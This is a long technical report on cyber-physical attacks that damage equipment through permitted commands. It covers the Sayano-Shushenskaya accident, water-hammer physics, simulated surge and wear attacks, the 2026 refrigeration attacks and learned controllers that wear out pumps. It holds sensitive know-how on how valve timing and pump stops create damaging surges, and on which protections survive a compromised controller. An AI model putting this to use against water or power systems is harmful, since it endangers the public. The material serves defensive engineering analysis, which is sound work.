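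### Was fatigue enough?

Rostekhnadzor published its findings about six weeks after the accident and called them interim, as Water Power Magazine noted. Frank Hamill, a hydropower engineer, has disputed them ever since. He argues in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* (Hamill, 2020) that cracked studs do not explain the force that threw the machine several metres upwards or the destruction of units 7 and 9. He suggests that the gates controlling the flow closed too fast and that the water below the turbines pulled away, then slammed back. In August 2009, Kutin had rejected a hydraulic shock as the explanation. Erpenbeck accepts fatigue as the root cause but considers the trigger unknown. He lists a pressure surge and an electrical fault among the possible triggers, and says the cracked studs should still have had plenty of strength.

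Published figures give a rough estimate of the studs' safety margin. Their steel could bear 530 MPa, so 80 sound studs could hold about 18,800 tonnes. With six nuts missing and only 35 percent of each remaining stud intact, they could hold about 6,100. Erpenbeck puts the upward force of the water on the cover at up to 6,500 tonnes and the weight pressing down at about 1,800, so the studs had to hold up to about 4,700. The safety margin had therefore shrunk from about 4 to 1.3, assuming that every stud carried an equal share. That is unlikely in a shaking machine with missing nuts, and once a few studs broke, the studs next to them had to carry more.

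Fatigue and ordinary water pressure could therefore explain the failure of unit 2 without an exceptional surge, though the calculation does not rule one out. The damage to units 7 and 9 is harder to explain, and the official account of the studs does not cover it. Those units may have spun out of control after losing their load, since their gates had not fully closed.

Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* reports that Rostekhnadzor found faults in design, operation and repair, and also held six senior officials responsible. Russia's Investigative Committee accused staff of letting unit 2 run for a long time with unsatisfactory vibration. In December 2014 a court convicted seven managers and employees of breaking safety rules, and sentenced the director and the chief engineer to six years in prison.

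The same commands from an attacker would have been a within-envelope attack only in the looser sense, because the rules allowed the crossings but the vibration had already passed its limit. Erpenbeck puts that limit at a little under 200 micrometres. Just before the accident the unit's vibration was 840 micrometres, while the next highest among the other units was about 200. Enforcing the limit depended on someone deciding to stop the machine. When engineers rebuilt the plant, they connected vibration monitoring to the protection system, which Fedorov and Petrenya call a first in world hydropower.

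### Studies of deliberate wear

A few researchers have modelled attackers who set out to shorten a machine's life. *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (Aftabi, Li and Sharkey, 2023) computes the false sensor readings and commands that a simulated attacker with limited time and access would use to make a machine fail soonest. Each falsification has to stay within a fixed band so that a simple detector would not notice it. In the model, wear grows at every step by an amount that depends on the state of the plant, plus random noise, and the machine fails when the total reaches a threshold.

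The calculated attack accelerated failure by almost 19 percent more than a random one. A narrower detection band reduced the effect but caused more false alarms. The study also tested an attack designed to push the measurements as far as possible from normal, which disturbed the readings more than the calculated attack but shortened the machine's life less.

These results show how such an attack could work but give little evidence of how much damage it would do in a real plant. In their power plant case study, Aftabi and colleagues chose the wear parameters at random and did no physical experiments. Their wear formula is linear, so a pressure that swings widely around its average causes no more wear than one that stays at the average. The formula can represent some kinds of slow drift, but not fatigue, where the size of the swings matters most.

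Castiglioni and colleagues simulated two attacks on an engine with a cooling system, one that cut the cooling short and one that falsified the temperature reading. A "stress" counter rose by 0.02 whenever the engine had been too hot for more than three of the last six steps, up to a maximum of 1. Both attacks drove the counter to its maximum within 10,000 steps. The attack on the cooling never set off the simulated detector, which was triggered only when the engine was too hot while its cooling was off.

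The counter never falls and needs just 50 bad steps to reach its maximum, so the maximum is easy to reach. It also has no connection to measured wear in a real engine. The temperature exceeded the model's limit, so the attack stayed only partly within permitted limits. When the attacker could falsify the sensor for at most 100 of the 10,000 steps, the engine spent little extra time overheated. This suggests that detecting and stopping such an attack early would prevent most of the harm.

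In related work on waste rather than wear, Ahamed and Roy (2026, first released in 2025) study attacks that increase a system's long-term energy use or emissions while its performance still looks acceptable. Their paper, *Generating Sustainability-Targeting Attacks For Cyber-Physical Systems*, measures the effect with an abstract cost, a sum of squared deviations and control effort. In a simulated system with two variables, the attack raised this cost from 8.47 to 23.81 (181 percent). The cost has no term for the ageing of equipment. The attack settles into a constant push that the controller must keep counteracting, much like slow drift.

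The attack that Ahamed and Roy claim escapes detection does not meet their own definition of stealthy, which requires the system to stay within 0.003 of its target. The end state they report is about 0.11 away, more than 35 times that limit.

None of these three studies used a physical machine. A convincing test would be slow and expensive because researchers would have to wear out several identical machines under attack and several more in normal service. Fatigue life varies even among identical machines, so researchers who tested only one machine in each group could not distinguish the effect of the attack from that variation.

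## How do valve and pump movements create damaging pressure?

One valve movement in a pipeline can produce a dangerous load within seconds, whereas fatigue and ageing usually take months or years to ruin a machine. Moving water is heavy, so stopping it takes a large force. This creates *water hammer*, a wave of pressure that runs along the pipe. Water hammer causes the bang when a washing machine shuts off its supply, and it can break a water main.

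### Stopping a column of water

Suppose a pipe one kilometre long carries water from a reservoir to a valve at 1 metre per second, and the valve shuts instantly. The water next to the valve stops, but the water behind it keeps coming, compressing it and stretching the pipe wall slightly. Each layer behind it then stops in turn. The boundary between stopped and moving water is the pressure wave, which travels back towards the reservoir at about 1,000 metres per second.

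The *Joukowsky equation* gives the rise in pressure:

Δ*p* = *ρ a* Δ*v*

Here *ρ* is the density of the liquid, *a* the speed of the wave and Δ*v* the change in flow speed. Each second, the wave slows 1,000 cubic metres of water, or 1,000 tonnes, for each square metre of the pipe's cross-section. Slowing that much water by 1 metre per second takes a force of a million newtons, so the pressure rises by a million pascals, or 10 bar. Many town mains normally run at 3 to 6 bar.

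The wave is slower in a pipe that stretches easily. Ayala Lozano (2026), in *Structural Vulnerability Assessment of Water Distribution Networks under Valve Closure Transients*, a master's thesis from the Polytechnic of Turin, gives the usual formula:

*a* = √(*K*/*ρ*) / √(1 + *KD*/(*Ee*))

*K* is the stiffness of water against compression, *E* the stiffness of the pipe material, *D* the pipe's diameter and *e* its wall thickness. A steel pipe with a diameter 50 times its wall thickness has a wave speed of about 1,200 metres per second. In a PVC pipe with a ratio of 20, the wave speed is about 375 metres per second. The same sudden stop therefore raises the pressure by about 12 bar in the steel pipe and less than 4 bar in the PVC pipe.

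### Why slow closing helps

In the one-kilometre pipe, the wave reaches the reservoir after one second. The reservoir's pressure stays the same, so the compressed water flows back into it, and a wave of falling pressure travels down the pipe, reaching the valve two seconds after it shut. This *return time* is 2*L*/*a*, where *L* is the length of the pipe. LMNO Engineering, which publishes hydraulic calculators, treats any closure within the return time as instantaneous, because the drop in pressure comes too late to reduce the peak.

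If the valve takes longer to close, the relief arrives while it is still closing and cancels part of the pressure rise. When the water slows evenly over *T* seconds and friction is small, the peak is the full Joukowsky rise multiplied by (2*L*/*a*)/*T*. Slowing the water over 20 seconds instead of 2 cuts the surge from 10 bar to 1 bar.

A rate limit works well here because the danger comes from the speed of a single movement. A valve limited to five percentage points per second takes 20 seconds to close from fully open, no matter who sends the command.

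But the limit has to suit the pipe. In a ten-kilometre pipe the return time is 20 seconds, so the same 20-second closing would produce the full 10 bar. A utility that extends a pipeline and keeps the old valve settings may lose its protection without noticing.

### What a rate limit leaves open

A limit on the valve's movement only indirectly limits how quickly the water slows. Half closing a valve on a long pipe may hardly slow the flow, because friction along the pipe restricts it more than the valve does. Most of the slowing then happens near the end of the valve's travel. If all the slowing happened in the last tenth of a 20-second closing, the water would stop in two seconds and the surge would again reach 10 bar.

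Ayala Lozano found this effect in simulations of a calibrated model of a water network. During an 80-second closing, the pressure stayed near its starting value for most of the time and changed sharply only towards the end. The thesis compares three closings at a steady rate with two staged ones, which spread the slowing of the water over several phases. Pressure is in metres of water, and ten metres is about 1 bar:

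| Closing | Highest pressure upstream | Lowest pressure downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 15 seconds | 54.1 m | −24.7 m |
| Steady, 40 seconds | 43.3 m | −10.4 m |
| Steady, 80 seconds | 35.5 m | −1.7 m |
| Staged, first version | 21.5 m | 12.0 m |
| Staged, second version | 22.5 m | 11.6 m |

The staged closings limited the pressure much better than any of the steady ones, so the pattern of the movement matters as well as its speed. The pressure also depended on the time of day, which a fixed rate limit doesn't take into account. The 15-second closing raised the pressure to 54.1 metres at 11 a.m., when demand was high and the water moved fast, but only to 35.0 metres at 3 a.m.

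Reflected waves can also add to the pressure. According to Neutrium's *Joukowsky Equation*, a reference page for engineers, the formula applies only to simple pipes without branches. When a wave reaches a junction of three equal pipes, two thirds of the pressure rise passes into each of the other two. If one of those pipes is closed at the far end, the wave reflects there and doubles the rise at that point. A surge of 10 bar would become 6.7 bar in the branch and 13.3 bar at its closed end. Walters and Leishear (2019) warn in *When the Joukowsky Equation Does Not Predict Maximum Water Hammer Pressures* that using the equation as an upper limit can lead engineers to underestimate the pressure.

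Trip limits may not catch such a peak. Pressure at the pumping station's sensor could stay below its limit while pressure at an unmonitored dead end several streets away rose well above what the pipe can bear. A sensor that reports only every few seconds may also miss a short peak.

Several devices can each stay within their own limits and still damage pipes together. Suppose three valves each close slowly enough to raise the pressure by 3 bar, and the pipes can withstand 6 bar above normal. If the three surges meet in one stretch of pipe, the pressure could rise by about 9 bar. Requiring every valve to move more slowly would help. A rule that only one valve may move at a time would also help, but operators may need to move several during a fire or a burst.

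Many pumps have no rate limit because "stop" is an on-off command. *Case Study for Hydraulic Transients*, an appendix to a US Army manual on pumping stations, calls pump shutdown the most common cause of surges in a typical station, where pumps stop and restart several times a day. In its example, the water in the pipe keeps moving after the pumps stop and leaves low pressure behind it. Gravity then pulls the water back until it hits the closed one-way check valves, and the pressure jumps about six seconds after the shutdown. The manual's main text, *TM 5-813-9*, says the surge is usually minor in flat country but can reach many times the normal operating pressure where pumps lift water a long way uphill.

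### Vapour pockets and cavitation

Low pressure can be as dangerous as high pressure. A pipe that normally runs at 3 bar above the atmosphere can lose only about 4 bar before it reaches a near vacuum, in which even cold water turns to vapour. The column of water then breaks, and a pocket of vapour opens between the two parts. These pockets tend to form at high points along the pipe. When the pressure recovers, the vapour condenses and the two columns collide. According to Neutrium, this second surge often exceeds the one the Joukowsky equation predicts. Frank Hamill's explanation of the Sayano-Shushenskaya accident, in which water below the turbines pulled away and slammed back, involves the same process on a huge scale.

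Ayala Lozano's lowest simulated pressure, −24.7 metres of head, is impossible in an ordinary water pipe, because the water would have vaporised at about −10 metres. The simulation evidently left out the vapour pocket, so it may also have missed the surge from the pocket's collapse. The thesis also mentions that low pressure can suck dirty water into the main through existing leaks.

*Cavitation* is the same process on a small scale, repeated continuously. If the pressure at a pump's inlet is too low, small vapour bubbles form, then collapse as they reach the higher pressure further in. Each collapse sends out a tiny shock wave. Over time these shocks pit the blades of the impeller, the wheel that drives the water, and the vibration damages seals and bearings. Partly closed valves can also cavitate, because pressure drops where the water speeds up through the narrow gap.

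Limiting how fast a valve moves does not prevent cavitation. A valve on a pump's inlet can move slowly, well within any rate limit, to a permitted position and stay there while the pump runs short of water. To prevent this, the limit on the valve's opening would have to depend on whether the pump is running and how much water it needs.

### Simulated attacks on water networks

Zeidan and Ostfeld (2022), in *Hydraulic Transient Assault Capabilities in Water Distribution Systems*, asked how much pressure an attacker could create by causing surges. They simulated sudden changes at several points in a network, followed the waves through the pipes and searched for the timing between changes that produced the highest pressure. The timing made a large difference at some locations. From one case study, they concluded that a deliberate surge can cause severe damage and even put a system out of use.

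The claim about timing is convincing because it follows from how waves add up. The damage is less certain because the pressures were only simulated. Accidental water hammer does break pipes, but whether a particular pipe breaks depends on its material, age, corrosion and damage from earlier loads, such as fatigue cracks. The worst case also assumes perfect timing. In a real network, trapped air slows the waves and customers open and close taps all day, so the peaks could easily miss each other. A utility can still use the worst case as an upper bound when deciding where to put protection.

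Ayala Lozano also converted each pressure into stress in the pipe wall, which showed that a map of pressure alone would have drawn attention to the wrong pipes. The steel pipes carried the highest stress but were strong enough for it. The pipe in most danger was made of asbestos cement. Its stress reached 111 percent of the material's estimated strength in the 15-second closing, compared with 73 percent in the 80-second closing and 44 percent in the better staged one.

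Even these figures do not predict bursts. Ayala Lozano used typical pipe strengths from the literature and intends the ratios for comparing pipes. A sound pipe might survive at 111 percent, and a corroded one might fail at 73 percent. The thesis suggests checking such predictions against records of past pipe failures, which would also be a good test of Zeidan and Ostfeld's claim.

Most research on attacks against water networks cannot show how valve and pump movements create damaging pressure, because its simulators leave out pressure surges. One common simulator, epanetCPA, builds on EPANET, the standard program for modelling water networks. EPANET calculates a series of steady states. When a valve closes, it calculates the flow before and after, but not the pressure wave in between. It can therefore show a tank overflowing or a district losing its supply, but not a pipe under sudden pressure.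 In a master's thesis, Douglas improved epanetCPA so that it no longer assumes customers always get all the water they want, which makes shortages more realistic but does not add pressure waves.

Dimas, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2023) likewise found that work on the resilience of water networks often overlooks surges. Like Ayala Lozano, they used TSNet, a free program that tracks pressure waves. They simulated sudden valve closings, pipe bursts and jumps in demand in two test networks to see whether good sites for water-quality sensors would also suit surge protection. In one network all five sensor sites were also critical points for surges, and in the other three of five were.

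### Krotofil's pump

In 2017, Marina Krotofil brought a rig to the Black Hat security conference with a water tank, a flow meter and a motor-driven pump between two valves. The pump had no electronic connection to the valves, but moving a valve could still make the pump cavitate because the same water ran through both. *Evil Bubbles* (Krotofil, 2017) therefore describes the physical process as a means of communication between machines.

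In the demonstration, sensors on the pump measured its inlet and outlet pressures, seal temperature and vibration, and together these readings revealed the cavitation. Krotofil assumed that an attacker would falsify other readings, such as the flow and the valve positions, because a pump takes time to break and staff might otherwise find the cause before the pump broke.

She then showed how to expose the false readings. Every pump has a known curve that relates the pressure it adds to the flow it delivers. The measured pressure corresponded to a flow of 21 to 22 US gallons per minute, but the flow meter read 53, so the two readings could not both be true. Since the real flow was low, at least one of the valves reported as open had to be partly closed.

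This check needs some readings that the attacker has not altered. If the attacker could also falsify the pump's pressure readings and keep all the numbers consistent, the contradiction would disappear. It therefore makes sense to connect the pressure sensors to a separate system. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because a faulty flow meter would produce the same mismatch. When asked whether products that monitor equipment health can detect attacks, Krotofil answered that they only supply the data for doing so. She also thought widespread attacks of this kind were unlikely in the near future, partly because an attacker cannot easily tell whether a distant pump is cavitating.

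### Protection that does not depend on the controller

Engineers protected pipes against water hammer long before anyone worried about intruders, and several of the older devices contain no software. They differ in how well they hold up when someone else controls the plant:

| Protection | How it works | If an intruder controls the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Surge tank | Water rises in an open shaft or compresses a cushion of air, which absorbs the surge | Still works |
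| Spring-loaded relief valve | Opens at a preset pressure and lets water out | Still works |
| Pump flywheel | Keeps the pump turning for a while after the power goes off, so the flow falls gradually | Still works |
| Slow-closing actuator | Limits how fast a valve can shut | Works if gearing or a damper sets the speed, but not if the controller can change it |
| Interlock | Blocks a dangerous command or stops the pump | Works if its wiring bypasses the controller, but not if it is part of the controller's program |

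Devices that protect against surges have drawbacks. *TM 5-813-9* notes that space and cost have limited the use of surge tanks in pumping stations, and that the ordinary pressure tanks in small water systems absorb some of a surge but are not designed for surge control. Relief valves do not prevent water hammer, so engineers often use them as a backup. Spring-loaded check valves that close before the flow reverses may protect the pump, but they leave the surge in the rest of the system. A flywheel makes the pump harder to start.

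As an example of an interlock, the American Public Works Association (APWA) gives a pressure switch after each pump that protects the main from overpressure. If the switch cuts the motor's power directly, an intruder who has compromised the controller cannot override it. But cutting the power stops the pump abruptly, which can itself cause a surge, so the system may still need a tank or a flywheel. Preventing cavitation requires a different switch that stops the pump when its inlet pressure is too low, because none of the surge devices in the table restores a pump's water supply.

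In *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (2024), Wright, who manages an Idaho National Laboratory programme that asks engineers to design out the worst consequences of an intrusion, told a US Senate subcommittee that analog safeguards are "impervious to cyberattack". The abstract of Krotofil's talk, in InfoconDB's *Evil Bubbles* (2017), seems to contradict this, since it lists analog equipment among the things an attacker can harm through the process. Both are right, because an intruder who controls the pumps cannot reprogram a spring-loaded relief valve but can still send surges towards it. The valve has to be large enough for the worst surge and sturdy enough to open many times.

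*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) describes an invented pumping station that staff control through a cloud service. In its worst case, an attacker switches the pumps on and off quickly until they break, causing an 18-month outage. The proposed remedy is a timer relay outside the network, which can delay a pump's restart regardless of the controller's commands. If the delay is long enough for the pressure waves to die away, it also prevents successive surges from the same pump from adding up. The relay does not reduce the surge from a single stop, and separate relays on several pumps would not prevent them from stopping together.

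The team in the exercise also chose a relay that can only turn the pump on or off, instead of a networked variable-speed drive. This gives an intruder less to manipulate. But a variable-speed drive can reduce water hammer by slowing the pump gradually at each planned stop, which a relay cannot do. A station on a long uphill pipe that made the same choice would need a flywheel, a surge tank or a slow-closing valve to compensate.

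## Have attackers done this since Stuxnet, and how much knowledge does it take?

No publicly documented attack since Stuxnet clearly meets all four conditions of a within-envelope attack. Attackers have opened valves and breakers, stopped pumps and rewritten control programs, but in most cases the harm was immediate or the attackers first had to remove a limit. The attacks on European supermarket refrigeration in October and November 2026 came closest, because the attackers used an ordinary function that spoils food only if it runs too long.

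### Incidents from 2014 to 2025

The best-known cases fail the strict test for different reasons:

| Incident | What the attackers did | Known physical result | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| German steelworks, reported in 2014 | Disrupted control components, by unknown commands | Severe damage after staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly | Unclear |
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Opened breakers at substations | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours | Fails: immediate loss of supply |
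| Substation near Kyiv, 2016 | Opened breakers and tried to disable protective relays | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Fails: immediate loss, and an attack on a limit |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Tampered with the safety instrumented system | Shutdowns, but no known damage | Fails: the limits were the target |
| District heating in Lviv, Ukraine, 2024 | Made heating controllers work from wrong measurements | About 600 buildings lost heating for up to two days | Fails: false readings |
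| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Opened a valve fully for four hours | Extra water in the river, but no damage | Fails: no harm |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Overwrote the software of control devices | Operators lost remote control, but generation continued | Fails: the harm did not come from process commands |

The steelworks suffered the worst damage, but Germany's Federal Office for Information Security disclosed the case in a few lines, without naming the plant or the commands. A blast furnace can be wrecked if staff lose control of it, so the attackers may not have sent it any harmful command.

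The Kyiv attack may have had a second, more destructive purpose. Analysts at Dragos later argued that the attackers expected staff to restore power by hand and tried to disable the relays so that this ordinary action would damage equipment. The attempt failed. If it had worked, the operators would have sent the harmful command themselves, but only after the attackers had removed a limit.

The Norwegian case was closer to the strict sense. Fully open is a permitted position for a dam valve because the dam may need to release water in a flood. The valve let out about 500 litres a second, a flow the river could easily carry, for a total of 7,200 cubic metres over the four hours. On a smaller river, the harm would have depended on how long that one permitted command stayed in force.

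The attackers in Poland had much larger aims. In *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), the director of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls the attacks a first for a European Union country and thinks they were meant to cut power and heating to a substantial part of the population. The attacks did not cause outages on that scale.

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

Frost on a freezer's cooling coil makes the coil less effective, so the controller periodically stops the cooling and briefly warms the coil. A technician can also start this *defrost* by hand. On October 11 and 12, 2026, attackers started defrosts remotely in shops across France and kept them running. They also set the target temperature to 50 °C, according to Xinhua's *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (2026), which cites the French broadcaster BFMTV.

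France's finance minister told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). That figure may include other businesses, since butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives were also affected. The chain Coopérative U said that 80 of its 2,000 stores were affected and that most of those had kept their refrigeration working. But some supermarkets threw away all their perishable stock, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026).

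Industry sources told BFMTV that losses could reach several million euros. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an analysis by the French security company Sekoia, cites store directors who spoke of tens of millions, including lost business.

A French government report also counted at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). On November 9 the government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The same unit had interfered with several small hydroelectric plants at the time of the refrigeration attack, causing moderate disruption.

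A second wave followed on the night of November 1 and, according to Sekoia, reached about a dozen European countries. Martin (2026) writes in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* that more than 50 shops in Belgium reported problems, as did smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A Swedish shop found its freezers set to 50 °C, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket refrigeration systems spreads across Europe* (2026). That same night, somebody reprogrammed cold rooms at three French blood service sites to reach 110 °C, but staff intervened.

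The temperature settings fail the strict test under any sensible limits, because no shop needs to set a freezer to 50 °C. The controllers still accepted them, so either the permitted range was very wide or the attackers had changed it.

The defrost command is a better candidate. Freezers need to defrost regularly, and the harm came from how long the defrost ran. The food must have warmed past any alarm limit meant to protect it, but an alarm does not shut equipment down as a trip does, and shutting down a freezer would not save the food anyway. In a shop with only an alarm, the defrost command alone might therefore meet all four conditions. The main harm was to the stock rather than the machines, which Krotofil and colleagues would class as production damage. The fires are an exception, and one plausible cause is defrost heaters running for hours instead of minutes.

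A narrower fixed range would have helped against only one of the two commands. A freezer limited to settings from −25 to −15 °C would reject 50 °C, provided that the attackers could not change the range. It would still accept a defrost command, which is either on or off and has no numeric value to check.

The defrost needs a time limit. If each defrost could last at most 30 minutes, with at least six hours between starts, the heaters could run for no more than two hours a day. Without the six-hour gap, an attacker could start the next defrost as soon as the last one ended. A technician may need longer to clear a badly iced coil, though, so the shop would need an override that works only on site.

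### Altered controllers at water and energy sites

Shahid Kaveh attacked American water utilities under its better-known name, CyberAv3ngers. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* reports that in November 2023 the group shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. "Stop" is a permitted command for a pump, but the reported effect was an interruption, not damage.

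*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, 2026) describes the group's sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the report on November 30. It found that the group had since moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, calls this sabotage of safety computers, which is somewhat stronger than Unit 42's wording.

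The most specific evidence comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI wrote with six other agencies and updated in July. At one American site, the attackers loaded an altered program into a controller. The altered version kept the logic that later stages of the process needed but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe operating limits. The agencies also found false data on operators' screens and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning.

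The advisory attributes this activity to Iranian-affiliated attackers, whom Unit 42 identifies as CyberAv3ngers. However, the two reports may not be independent evidence of the tampering. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes Unit 42's findings, credits the account of rewritten safety logic to the US agencies. It lists only searching for controllers and communicating with them as confirmed by Unit 42's own data.

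None of these accounts reports broken machinery. The agencies describe disrupted operations and, in a few cases, financial loss. According to ThreatRoundup, Unit 42 does not claim that any water became unsafe. The security company LevelBlue describes similar effects from attacks on Minnesota water systems in July 2026. In Braham, attackers disabled controls for the well and the treatment plant, and for a time residents depended on water already in the tower. In Plymouth, staff switched to manual procedures and reported no effect on water levels or quality.

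An attack with suspected links to Iran caused a longer interruption in Britain that month, shutting down a small power generator for four days, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The four-day shutdown alone is not evidence of damage, because it may even mean that the protection worked.

The tampering described in the advisory fails the strict test more clearly than the defrost command does, because it removed limits. It would still help an attacker prepare to cause slow damage, because a machine without working alarms can run too hot for weeks before anybody notices.

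### How much does an attacker need to know?

Langner holds that Stuxnet's tactics are general and that attackers could use them without a state's resources. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, he argues that Stuxnet's own developers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty ones respond quite differently. Only a state could run such tests, but an attacker content with cruder damage to ordinary equipment does not need a copy of a secret plant, and many plants use the same controllers.

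Krotofil gives more weight to the difficulties. She and her colleagues treat access to the control system as only the start of an attack. The attacker must then learn how the process responds to each change, while the plant's control loops counteract the change and its alarms may reveal it. The attacker may also be unable to tell whether the attack is working, as with her cavitating pump. Zhen and colleagues found that manipulating arbitrary inverters achieves little, even with full control of them, which supports her view.

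Much of the disagreement over how much knowledge an attack takes disappears once the intended effect is clear. The refrigeration attackers needed almost no knowledge of the individual shops, because every shop had a defrost function that warms the coil. China's Ministry of State Security said the attack involved no particularly sophisticated technology and that the commands appeared legitimate, according to Global Times' *French supermarket cyberattacks highlights physical risks of hacking* (2026). The attack resembles what Langner warned about, a simple effect repeated across many sites with the same equipment. The attackers also had little control over the outcome. Losses ranged from nothing in some shops to everything in others, and it is unclear whether anyone intended the fires.

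Burning out a particular pump over a year without setting off an alarm would be much harder. The attacker would have to know how quickly the windings heat and cool, how worn the bearings already are, and what the maintenance staff would notice. A copy of the control program provides only some of this information. The security company Trend Micro compares such a copy to a blueprint, but points out that a plant also includes mechanical processes that no controller runs and steps that depend on people.

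The altered program at the American site is the best sign that attackers are learning more. Someone understood it well enough to override the safety instructions and leave the rest working. But a person who learns from a program that a pump stops at 90 °C may still not know how long it would last at 85 °C. Krotofil's argument still seems stronger for slow, targeted damage, and the public record since Stuxnet contains no clear counterexample.

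### Has AI reduced the need for expertise?

There is good evidence that AI makes intrusion faster. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The campaign did not involve physical sabotage, so it does not show whether AI can work out which pattern of commands would ruin a machine.

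The physical attacks of 2026 do not provide that evidence either. The FBI advisory attributes the altered programs to people who used the controller manufacturers' own software, and an attacker would hardly need AI to choose a defrost function. A rise in the number of attacks would not be enough evidence, because faster intrusion alone could cause it.

AI can probably help an outsider understand a copied program sooner. Current models routinely write and analyse software far longer than a typical pump controller's program, and they can read the manuals and alarm lists that go with it. They help less with facts that nobody has recorded, such as the condition of a particular bearing, and experimenting on the real plant risks discovery.

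Joo and Kim's experiment at the air-drying plant shows that language models can operate a real process, but they had legitimate access and the aim was to run the plant well. A direct test would compare how well people with no process training, some with AI and some without, can produce a specified kind of wear in a simulated plant. It is reasonable to guess that AI has reduced the need for process expertise, but the evidence will remain indirect until someone publishes such a comparison.

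### Why the record may be incomplete

Slow damage looks like ordinary failure, so it is much easier to overlook than an attack that spoils food or stops a power station. A technician who finds a burnt-out motor will usually replace it, and may have no reason to check who sent the start commands over the previous year. By the time anybody suspects sabotage, the logs may have been overwritten and the motor scrapped. Companies may also prefer not to publish what they find. Even Stuxnet went unidentified for about three years, although the Iranian engineers had far more reason than most to expect an attack.

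A few sabotaged pumps can go unnoticed among ordinary failures. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, ten at each of 100 stations, and normally loses 50 a year. If the failures are independent, chance alone will often move the yearly total up or down by about seven. If an attacker ruined five more pumps, each at a different station, the increase would not stand out in that total.

Five failures at one station would be easier to spot. Each station loses a pump once every two years on average, so the chance of losing five or more in one year is about 1 in 6,000. Among 100 stations, chance would produce such a cluster in about one year in sixty. But a bad batch of bearings could also cause one, so the utility would still have to examine the pumps and the commands they had received.

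The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that slow attacks are rare, though it is not evidence that they are common. Attackers might not bother with them because slow sabotage requires months of undetected access, and a group that wants attention gets more of it from hundreds of shops throwing away food than from a pump that fails two years early.

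## Can a learned controller wear out equipment with no attacker?

A pump can also fail two years early because its own controller wore it out. Learned controllers often change their commands rapidly and needlessly, a behavior known as *jitter*, unless their designers take steps to prevent it. There is good evidence that jitter occurs, including from a real drone and a real robot arm, but much less evidence of how much it shortens equipment life.

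### A reward that leaves out wear

A controller trained by reinforcement learning follows a *policy*, a rule that turns readings into actions and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward from its actions over time. This takes a lot of trial and error, so designers usually train the policy in a simulator before installing it on the real machine. If the reward doesn't account for wear, training doesn't adjust the policy to reduce it.

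In a hypothetical water tank, the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute when the pump is on and falls by 2 when it is off. Each minute the controller chooses on or off, then loses one point for every centimetre between the level and its target. If the level starts 1 centimetre too low, the highest-scoring policy is to switch every minute, which keeps the level within 1 centimetre of the target. This policy loses 1 point a minute and starts the pump 720 times a day. A controller that alternates five minutes on with five minutes off loses an average of 2.6 points a minute but starts the pump only 144 times a day.

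Training on this reward would favour constant switching, even though it would soon ruin the pump. The motor windings in the earlier pump example would be 120 degrees hotter after 40 minutes. Deducting points for each start would make the gentler controller score higher only if the deduction exceeded 4 points.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explained mathematically why policies tend towards extremes. They considered a command *a* between −1 and 1 that affects the system in proportion to its size. The part of the total reward that depends on the command is then

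*pa* − *c*(*a*)

where *p* is the benefit per unit of command at that moment and *c*(*a*) is any cost that the reward attaches to the command. With no such cost, the best command is 1 when *p* is positive and −1 when it is negative. Engineers call this *bang-bang* control. If the cost is the size of the command, the best choice is either an extreme or zero. A squared cost, *a*², favours intermediate commands, because the best value is then *p*/2 as long as that is within range.

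Seyde and colleagues restricted four learning algorithms to the two extreme values of every command. On simulated robots, the restricted versions generally performed as well as the originals. Unrestricted policies also chose mostly extreme commands on several tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart and the reward favoured small commands, the policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and then commands near zero to keep it there. All of these tests were simulated, so switching between extremes caused no wear.

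### Exploration, noise and delay

The way a policy learns can also encourage extreme actions. Early in training, the policy has to try many actions to find out which ones earn a reward, and extreme actions take it further from where it started. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare, policies restricted to extreme actions learned faster on two of three tasks.

A learned controller can keep oscillating when doing so no longer helps. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, used a tracking task with no noise or delay, in which the ideal command equalled the remaining error. The trained policies still behaved almost like on-off switches. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policies learned to oscillate early in training and never stopped.

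Sensor noise is another cause. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit on how fast a command can change as

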